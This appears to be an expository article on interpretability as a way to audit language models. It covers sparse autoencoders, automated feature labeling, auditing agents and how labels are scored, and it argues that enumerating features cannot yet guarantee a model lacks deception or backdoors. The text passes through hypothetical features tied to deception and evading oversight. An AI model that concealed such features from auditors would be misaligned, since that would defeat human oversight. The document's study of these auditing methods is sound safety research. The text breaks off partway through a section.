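# Automated feature labeling and auditing agents as ways to review a whole model

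## What it would mean to check everything inside a model

Automated feature labeling and auditing agents are two ways of using language models to inspect other language models. In feature labeling, one model writes a short description of each internal unit of another, often for millions of units. An auditing agent is a language model that plans and carries out an investigation of another model, using tools such as a chat window to that model or a program that reads its internal state. Both are motivated by safety, since developers want to know whether a model might deceive its users or carry a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). Tests of behavior can only partly answer this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Looking inside the model might show that a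 capability is absent, and the most ambitious way to look is to examine every part of the model.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation for each token. The obvious way to check a model would be to go through its neurons one at a time and record which text activates each one.

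This plan fails for most neurons in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The label "Korean text" would be right some of the time, but even a reviewer who listed all four would not know which of them the neuron was responding to on a given occasion.

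The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more at nearly right angles. Because the angles are not exact, one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

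Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of artificial features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one run, the network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, it stored only the two most important. It stored more than two when each feature was rarely active, but their directions were not all perpendicular, so the features interfered with one another.

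Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a neuron can mix concepts without any superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with an example. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron. They concluded that forcing neurons to be sparse would not be enough to make a language model cleanly readable, and that it was better to take an ordinary model and separate the concepts afterwards.

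### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large set. The items are features, each one a direction that is meant to stand for a single concept, and the whole set is the dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes how active each feature $i$ is, given the activations $x$:

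$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions, each in proportion to its activity:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$F$ is the number of features, which the researcher chooses, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are weights and offsets that the autoencoder learns. Training minimizes

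$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\right]$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder toward explaining each token with few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with Korean text at (1, 0), citations at (−0.5, 0.87) and HTTP requests at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts and the second's with two, so no single label fits either neuron. Now let the encoder and the decoder both use these three directions, with every offset at zero. A token of Korean text at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of these activations with each direction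 and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so only the Korean feature is active, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals the input. The other two concepts work the same way, so each feature can have a single label.

This works because the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. If Korean text and a citation occur together, each at strength 1, the encoder activates the right two features but only at half strength. If all three concepts occur together at that strength, their arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the encoder can't recover any of them.

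Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some responded to ordinary subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science. Others responded to deception, power-seeking or backdoors in code, which is why safety researchers took an interest.

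### Full enumeration and the targeted audit

Breaking a model's activity down into separate features gives a reviewer a list to go through. Without that step, the reviewer would have to search the space of possible activations point by point, which is impossible because that space grows exponentially with the size of the network.

In 2022, before anyone had a dictionary for a large model, Elhage and colleagues hoped to find grounds for saying that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive. They argued that a list of all the model's features would provide a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of its computation. A reviewer could then make statements about every feature, including those nobody had thought to look for, which is why they saw the list as a way to catch "unknown unknowns". The obstacle was superposition, in which the directions of features overlap. Without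 it, listing the neurons would be enough. Because of the overlap, a researcher cannot even find one feature, subtract its direction and look for the next in what is left.

Researchers call this idea enumerative safety. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, credited it to Elhage and colleagues and described it as an ambitious dream of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously. The procedure is full enumeration, which means listing and checking every feature and concluding that none is dangerous. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) sets a strict standard, under which a model is safe if all its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if even one is harmful or has unknown behavior.

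Checking everything inside a model would be valuable because it would support claims about the model's worst-case behavior. Olah (2023) observed in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning usually deals with average behavior over some range of inputs, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests. A complete set of features might cover all of a model's behavior "in some sense", because the same features apply whatever the input is. Olah acknowledged that the idea was vague and highly speculative.

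In a targeted audit, investigators start with a suspicion or a lead, look for particular problems, and leave most of the model unexamined. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between exploring which features exist, for which sparse autoencoders work well, and investigating a behavior already identified, for which a simple classifier trained on activations is often more direct. Cost leads researchers to the narrower task even when they use dictionaries. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), for example, judged it prohibitively expensive to explain features in detail and concentrated on those that bear on safety.

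Auditing and full enumeration also differ in what they can prove. An audit can prove that a model has a problem, such as a backdoor, by finding one example. If it finds nothing, the model may still have problems that this search, with its particular leads, missed. Full enumeration is supposed to make finding nothing evidence that the model has no such problems.

### The three premises

For it to do so, three things have to be true:

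1. Completeness: the dictionary contains every feature that the model uses.
2. Accuracy: each label (the short description of a feature) is right about whatever in that feature matters for safety.
3. Recognition: a reviewer who reads the label of a dangerous feature sees the danger and flags the feature for closer review.

If all of this holds and the reviewer has flagged nothing, then no feature of the model is dangerous, because a dangerous one would be in the dictionary, its label would reveal the danger, and the reviewer would have caught it. This reasoning is valid, but if any premise is false, a dangerous feature can pass the review unflagged, and the final report will look the same as it would for a harmless model.

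The idea that a catalog of features could be complete depends on a substantial theory of how networks work. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains that a large enough catalog would describe a model completely if everything the model does consists of handling features as directions and each direction stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts take this form and that not all do. Templeton and colleagues say their own feature dictionaries are incomplete. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, raises the further worry that risk often comes from high-level behavior rather than any single feature, so even a full list might contain only harmless entries.

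Accuracy is a hard condition to meet, because a label can be true and still leave out the part that matters. For example, a feature might respond to chemistry homework in nearly all the examples the labeler saw, but occasionally to instructions for a nerve agent. The label "chemistry homework" would be a fair summary, but useless for the review because it omits the dangerous case. High average accuracy isn't enough either. If 99 percent of the labels in a dictionary of ten million features are right, 100,000 are still wrong, and the review fails if even one of those belongs to a dangerous feature. Some features may have no good label, because a model's basic variables might not match any concept that people find interpretable, a possibility acknowledged in the essay on the strong feature hypothesis.

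Recognizing which features relate to safety looks like the easy part, and researchers have already automated it. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a language model to classify features as related to safety or not, based on their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for feature dictionaries. The model's instructions list the relevant topics, including violence, deception, privacy leaks, bias, refusals and moral judgment. This is a sensible way to find features that deserve attention, but it sorts them by subject, and a feature about a dangerous subject isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model needs some representation of deceit to summarize a crime novel. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying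 are different things.

Elhage and colleagues saw this difficulty from the start. They noted that "There is no deceptive behavior feature" is not quite the statement one wants, since any model that represents the world will also represent its unsavory parts. A better statement would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some computation. To support that claim, labels would have to cover what a feature does in the model as well as what text activates it, and the reviewer would need to know which roles are dangerous.

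Small doubts about each premise also add up. Suppose a model has exactly one dangerous feature, and each premise independently has a 90 percent chance of holding for that feature. The review then has a 73 percent chance of catching it, which is respectable for a search but well short of a guarantee.

These premises matter only when someone wants to conclude that there is nothing to find. If a reviewer discovers a feature that causes a model to deceive, and experiments confirm it, that finding is still valid even if half the dictionary is missing.

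### Why people cannot do it by hand

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, covered only one of its layers and had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In the largest, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 11.7 million to review. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 98 years to read through them, and even the smallest dictionary would take more than eight. One minute is also very little time to look at examples, think of a description and consider whether it conceals something.

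Olah worried in 2023 that there might be too many features to understand, even after researchers had found a way around the exponential size of activation space. He hoped the features would form families, such as one feature per famous person or per language, so that people could understand them in bulk, much as they can understand a large database without reading every row. The other option he saw was to have AI systems do the work, but he had reservations, chiefly about whether anyone should trust the model that is helping.

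Researchers have mostly taken that other route, either by labeling everything or by using auditing agents. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, reasoning that inspection by hand would not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Others have since labeled the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way. Labeling aims at full enumeration, and all three premises apply to it directly. An auditing agent chooses and follows its own leads, as a human investigator would. It does not need a complete dictionary of features, and it may find in hours what someone reading labels would never reach. But its audit is targeted, so if it finds nothing, the three premises cannot be used to judge how much that result is worth.

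## How a language model writes a label for a feature

To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher can collect passages of text that activate it and look for what they have in common. In automated labeling, a language model called the explainer looks for the pattern instead. In the basic method, the explainer is given a set of passages with the active tokens marked, but not the target model's weights or calculations, and it writes a short summary of the pattern. The label therefore depends heavily on which passages the researchers select.

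### From text to label

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the target model and record its activations at one layer.
2. Pass those activations through the sparse autoencoder's encoder to find how active each feature is on each token. (For neurons, skip this step.)
3. For each feature, choose some short passages in which it is active.
4. Mark the active tokens and note the strength of each activation.
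5. Show the passages to the explainer and ask for a short description of the pattern.
6. Save the answer as the feature's label.

This example uses an invented feature with activations between 0 and 10. The first six passages below activate it on the tokens between angle marks, and the last two do not activate it.

| Passage | Peak activation |
|---|---|
| He «disabled the smoke alarm» before lighting a cigarette. | 9.6 |
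| She «took the battery out» of the smoke alarm. | 9.3 |
| Guests keep «switching off the smoke alarms» in their rooms. | 8.9 |
| The guard «unplugged the camera» above the back door. | 5.1 |
| The script «turns off logging» before it copies the files. | 3.8 |
| They «muted the baby monitor» and went to sleep. | 1.4 |
| The smoke alarm woke the whole street. | 0 |
| She switched off the kitchen light. | 0 |

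An explainer that saw only the three strongest passages could reasonably write "disabling smoke alarms". That label is too narrow, because the feature also responds to the camera, the logging and the baby monitor. A reviewer looking for signs that the model might evade oversight would probably skip the feature. The same three passages fit "switching things off", which is too broad, because the kitchen light does not activate the feature.

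The passages with the strongest activations are too similar to determine the right label. The narrow label doesn't cover the passages from the middle and bottom of the range, and the broad label would wrongly include the inactive ones. An explainer given all eight passages could write "disabling something that watches for trouble", which fits every row.

The language model that writes a label often receives only passages that activate the feature, which makes overly broad labels hard to avoid. In 2025, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reported that automatic labels are often too broad. Its remedy was to test each label against sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

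### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

The best-known early use of the procedure was OpenAI's labeling of GPT-2's neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 and built GPT-4's prompt for each neuron from the few excerpts that activated it most. In their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that the excerpts with the strongest activations had worked better than random ones. According to the research group EleutherAI, the prompt listed an excerpt's tokens one per line, each followed by its activation. Neuronpedia still uses a modified version of this format to produce its *oai_token-act-pair* labels.

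The format of the prompt can affect whether the explainer's label includes the condition that matters. In 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* tested GPT-4 on puzzles with known correct labels. One puzzle neuron responded to language about stopping or preventing something, but only when it was negated. With the original prompt, GPT-4 wrote "verbs related to cessation or stopping", which omits the negation. With a different prompt format, its label correctly described negative sentences containing the verb "stop". Another neuron responded only to historically inaccurate years. The original prompt led to a label about years in historical events, while the alternative produced "incorrect historical dates". Both faulty labels named the right subject, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

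Bills and colleagues had noticed that labels could be too broad, and they tried to fix this by revising them. They asked GPT-4 to write counterexamples to its label, measured how the neuron responded to them, and had GPT-4 rewrite the label using the results. For the invented feature, GPT-4 might propose a sentence about a kitchen light as a counterexample to "switching things off", then narrow the label if the feature didn't activate. OpenAI reported that revision raised the labels' scores, but that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly and GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did.

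Part of the difficulty was that so many neurons are polysemantic, which no explainer can fix. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which the OpenAI team searched for directions that GPT-4 could label well. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated. The directions they found scored much higher on average than neurons in the same layer. But this kind of search favors directions that are easy to describe, which may not be the ones the model relies on. Sparse autoencoders offered another way to find directions, without using labels in training.

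### Labeling the features of a dictionary

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders. The target models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and each dictionary had between 16,000 and 262,000 features. The explainer was a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. For each feature, it received 40 passages of 32 tokens as ordinary text, with markers around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed afterwards.

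The passages came from a sample of ten million tokens, and the choice of sample affected which features could get a label. In the 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma, an average of 15 percent of features per layer never activated on this sample. On text closer to Gemma's training data, the figure was 1 percent. Paulo and colleagues expected passages of 32 tokens to be long enough for most features but too short for those that depend on longer stretches of text.

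Their prompt told the explainer to keep the description short, leave out uninformative examples and not list several possible interpretations. These instructions are sensible for producing a readable label, but they favor the most common pattern in the examples. This is one way a feature could end up labeled "chemistry homework" even though it occasionally responds to instructions for a nerve agent.

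Paulo and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages: taking the strongest, drawing at random from all activating passages, and drawing evenly from each part of the activation range. In one test, a second model used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the active ones. Median accuracy was 0.73 for labels based on the strongest passages, 0.76 for random draws and 0.77 for even draws. Labels assigned to the wrong features scored 0.51. The average differences between the three methods are small, and labels based on the strongest passages scored slightly higher on a measure of textual similarity.

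For individual features, the choice of passages could matter much more. Given only the strongest passages for one feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the wider label raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95. Another feature responded to food, especially leftovers. The explainer captured this from the strongest passages, with 0.89 accuracy, but from the whole range it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, with 0.57 accuracy. Labels from the strongest passages were generally better at excluding inactive text and worse at covering weak activations, so a reviewer might want one label of each kind.

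Other changes to the procedure made little difference. Raising the number of passages from 10 to 40 lifted median accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help much. An 8-billion-parameter explainer scored 0.70 and the 70-billion-parameter one 0.76, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeler each scored 0.75. Developers can also fine-tune an explainer for the job, have it write several labels, and keep the one that scores best. But if people and much larger models do no better from the same passages, the passages may not contain the missing information.

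### Labels based on what a feature does

Everything so far describes only the text that activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, but it would get the label "periods" in either case. The same year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported that OpenAI's labels had "little to no causal efficacy", meaning they were of little use for predicting what happens when a researcher changes the neuron.

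A feature can need two descriptions because it is in the middle of a computation. The layers before it determine which text activates it, and the layers after it determine how it affects the output. The model has to predict the next token, so a feature that responds to one thing is often useful for making something else more likely to follow.

To write an output-based label, researchers intervene on the feature. Paulo and colleagues took passages that activate the feature, cut each one off at the first active token, and added the feature's direction to the model's activations there to turn the feature up. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change, and gave the explainer the tokens whose probability rose most. One worked example in their prompt, labeled "numbers", includes the passage "Given 4x is less than 10," after which the tokens "4" and "10"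 became more likely. It also includes a passage about insurance claims, where "one" and "more" became more likely.

Suppose turning up the smoke-alarm feature makes words such as "unnoticed", "silently" and "undetected" more likely. Its input label would still be "disabling something that watches for trouble", but its output label would be something like "acting without being noticed". A safety reviewer would learn more from the output label, because it describes what the feature pushes the model toward.

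Some features are hard to label except by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description. Across many features, those with poor input labels tended to have slightly better output labels. Paulo and colleagues also expect output labels to remain usable as models become more capable, because the conditions that activate a feature may become too complicated to summarize while its effect on the next token stays simple.

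Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the two descriptions differ. They gave each of 250 features of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, an input label and an output label. Both labels passed their tests for 215 of the features. In 29.3 percent of these, the two labels expressed the same concept. One such feature responded to construction materials and promoted words like "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7 percent, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted place names such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7 percent, they found no connection. One of those features responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

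Whether two subjects are "same" or "related" is a matter of judgment, and Liu and colleagues used a language model to help them decide. Someone else might count tourism and Malibu as the same subject. Other cases are clearer. Neuronpedia gives the label "isolation and individualism" to a feature that responds to the word "alone". When Liu and colleagues amplified this feature, the words "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" and "terrible" became more likely. A reviewer who read only the Neuronpedia label would not expect that effect.

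### Explainers that run their own experiments

A label based on a fixed set of passages is a guess about how the feature behaves on other text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every feature description as a hypothesis that needs testing. In agentic labeling, the explainer tests its own labels. It proposes a label, writes new inputs that should and should not activate the feature if the label is correct, runs them through the target model, and revises the label when the results contradict it.

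An early system of this kind, MAIA (2024), studied neurons in vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it could generate and edit images, observe how a neuron responded, and plan its next experiment. For artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

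*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a comparable system for language models. InterpAgent starts with one or more candidate labels. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then records the activations. It ranks the candidates by their average rank across seven measures, which range from a statistical comparison of the activations to a language model's rating of the label. It then looks at where the best candidates did worst, writes new ones, and repeats the cycle, typically four or five times. If two labels with different meanings remain about equally well supported, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

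For one feature, the loop added a detail that the one-shot label had missed. The one-shot label, written from the strongest passages alone, was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent wrote prompts to match this label, but they activated the feature no more than the control prompts did. The label had the subject right but left out that the text was informal French, which all four revised labels added. Prompts written to match the best revised label activated the feature about 2.5 standard deviations more strongly than controls.

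InterpAgent can also intervene on a feature to check its effect. In one test, it amplified a feature that it had labeled as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. The unmodified model had continued "Hello, my name is" with a Michael from the University of Iowa. With the feature amplified, the model continued with a Carlos from a university in Costa Rica.

The overall gain is harder to establish. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the one-shot label. This happened for 79 percent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, 83 percent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64 percent of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label. But each one-shot label was compared with four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80 percent of the time.

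Gemini's result matches the chance baseline, and Claude's differs from it by only two features out of 60. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won nearly twice as often as chance predicts, which suggests that a typical revision made the label worse. Revision may still have helped greatly with some features, as it did with the French one, because a count of wins doesn't measure the size of each improvement. The tests are also noisy. Two of the revised French labels had almost the same wording, yet prompts written for one activated the feature more than controls did, while prompts written for the other activated it less.

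In a comparison on 26 features with GPT-4o mini, a one-shot label took one call to the language model, about 730 tokens and seven seconds. An InterpAgent label took 13 calls, about 16,900 tokens and nearly three minutes, and cost about 34 times as much.

One way to limit this work is to choose which features to study. A second part of InterpAgent takes groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and looks for features that are much more active in one group than in the others. For Germanic languages it found 753 candidates, of which 30 passed a check by a language model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the search on a small model for Python code, where it found two of the four neurons whose functions the model's designers had already worked out by hand. The search makes InterpAgent useful for a targeted audit, but someone has to supply the groups of prompts, so it will not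 look for a danger that nobody has thought of.

Liu and colleagues built a more thorough agent, DAFI, which writes the input and output labels described above and a third label for the connection between them. DAFI narrows the input label if prompts that should activate the feature do not, and adds exclusions if closely related prompts also activate the feature. It can also try every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template such as "The ...", which can reveal triggers missing from the stored passages.

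In a combined test of activating and non-activating prompts on 100 features, DAFI's input labels scored 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for SAGE, an earlier agent. DAFI's output labels scored 67 percent, compared with 28 percent for a method that describes the changed tokens without revising the result. These gains look more reliable than InterpAgent's, but some of them may come from fitting the tests, because DAFI revises its labels until they pass these same tests and then keeps the best version. DAFI also uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, about 45 times as many as InterpAgent.

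### Whether the experiments improve the answer

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent with a one-shot explainer more directly. They studied parts of the model itself rather than features. Most of these parts were attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. They used six tasks for which researchers had already published an account of the parts involved. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could design prompts, inspect attention and swap activations between inputs, and it made about 14 tool calls for each part. The one-shot explainer was also Claude Opus 4.1, but it was given a fixed set of experimental results.

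Both systems came fairly close to the published descriptions, and the agent had no consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues argue that this does not show whether the agent's experiments were worthwhile, because agreement with published work is a poor test. The published answer may be doubtful. In one study, researchers described a head as attending to the previous token, but over 150 new examples the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. Comparing final answers also ignores the agent's checks of its hypotheses on new prompts, which the one-shot explainer cannot do.

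The explainer may also have learned the answer in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John task without giving it any data, it listed the heads involved and their roles from memory. To test how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. Performance held up at moderate levels of noise and fell sharply when noise made up more than 70 percent of the mixture. So the systems were using the evidence, although memory may have helped them when the evidence was poor. Features in a newly trained dictionary have no published labels that an agent could have memorized, so it may do worse on them than its success on famous examples suggests.

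Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good set of descriptions should group interchangeable heads together. They applied the test to five of the tasks. The human experts' groupings scored clearly above the average of both systems on four, and the agent beat the one-shot explainer on only two.

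## How labels are tested and how often they are wrong

A label amounts to a prediction that the feature will be active on text that fits the label and inactive on other text. To test the prediction, researchers give the label to another language model, called the scorer, and have it guess where the feature is active. The closer its guesses are to the real activations, the higher the label's score. This test has several versions, and a label can score well on one and badly on another.

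### Predicting every activation

In 2023, OpenAI tested its labels for GPT-2's neurons by simulation. The scorer, again GPT-4, read a passage and used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

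Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

This formula gives most weight to the strongest activations, so a label can miss the weaker ones and still score well. For example, the invented smoke-alarm feature had activations of 9.6, 9.3 and 8.9 on the three smoke-alarm passages, 5.1 on the camera, 3.8 on the logging, 1.4 on the baby monitor and 0 on the last two passages. If each passage counts as a single reading, and the scorer predicts 10 wherever the label fits and 0 elsewhere, the narrow label "disabling smoke alarms" scores 0.91. The correct label, "disabling something that watches for trouble", scores only 0.71, because the scorer predicts the same activation for the baby monitor as for the smoke alarms. A scorer that guessed the strengths better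 would narrow the gap, but the label contains no information about them.

The choice of test passages can make this worse. OpenAI typically scored a label on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. To check whether the strong passages were inflating their own features' scores, Cunningham and colleagues rescored the features on random passages alone. They concluded that the strong passages did not explain the high scores, but noted that random-only scoring probably underrates sparse features, which are less likely to be active in any given passage.

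Even on this forgiving test, most of OpenAI's labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores fell sharply as the target model grew. About 1,700 of the 307,200 labels, or 0.6 percent, reached 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered a label to explain most of a neuron's strongest activations. These results are from 2023 and concern neurons. Researchers now mostly label features and have other ways to test the labels.

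### Yes-or-no tests

Paulo and colleagues argued that, because a sparse feature is nearly always at zero, what matters most is whether it is active at all. They proposed several tests that ask only this, and that are much cheaper to run than simulation. Three of them are now in common use:

- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
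- For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the passages into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random non-activating one.

Detection ranks the smoke-alarm labels correctly. The right label classifies all eight passages correctly, "switching things off" gets seven, and "disabling smoke alarms" gets five.

Unlike detection, fuzzing checks whether a label identifies the right token, but a label can pass fuzzing while giving no useful information about context. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because so many passages contain such a verb.

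Embedding scores depend on similarity of subject, so they underrate labels about grammar and small connecting words. The label for a feature that responds to words such as "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. Another feature's label scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. It mentioned movement and direction, which most of the activating passages involved, but the simulation scorer could not identify which words activated the feature.

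Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding scores. They also asked people to rate 81 labels against passages of text. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

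The table shows median scores for features of Gemma 2 9B, with the interquartile range in brackets. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Score | Labels for a trained dictionary | Labels for an untrained dictionary | Labels assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
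| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | not given | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

With a typical label, the scorer therefore sorts about three in four passages correctly, and a quarter of the labels score 0.63 or less on detection. The labels are informative but far less accurate than full enumeration requires. The explainer and scorer were both Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### Why a good score can hide a bad label

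Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant text for each feature. Yet they tested labels on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, as researchers usually do. Such a balanced test greatly understates how often a label is wrong in ordinary text.

Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 10,000 passages. Its label correctly identifies 90 percent of the passages that activate the feature and rejects 95 percent of the others. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, the label classifies 90 + 95 = 185 of the 200 correctly, for a score of 0.925. This score would be well above those of most labels in the table.

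Now apply the label to a million ordinary passages. The feature is active in 100 of them, and the label picks out 90. It also wrongly picks out 5 percent of the remaining 999,900, which is 49,995 passages. The share of its picks that really activate the feature is

$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.18 percent. The label describes a category about 500 times as large as the one that the feature responds to.

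The label would have to exclude about 99.991 percent of the non-activating passages for even half of its picks to be right. A test with 100 such passages is far too small to show that. Even if the label were right on all 100, its true error rate could be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 30,000 wrong picks per million passages.

Using random passages as counterexamples also makes the test too easy. If a feature responds to a word only in one kind of context, the test needs passages with the same word in other contexts, and a random sample will contain hardly any. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from features whose directions are close to that of the feature being tested. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels were not specific enough to distinguish between such features.

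### Testing the highest-scoring labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of OpenAI's best labels, drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8, with sentences chosen to expose mistakes. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the label. When they checked the test sentences by hand, more than 95 percent were valid.

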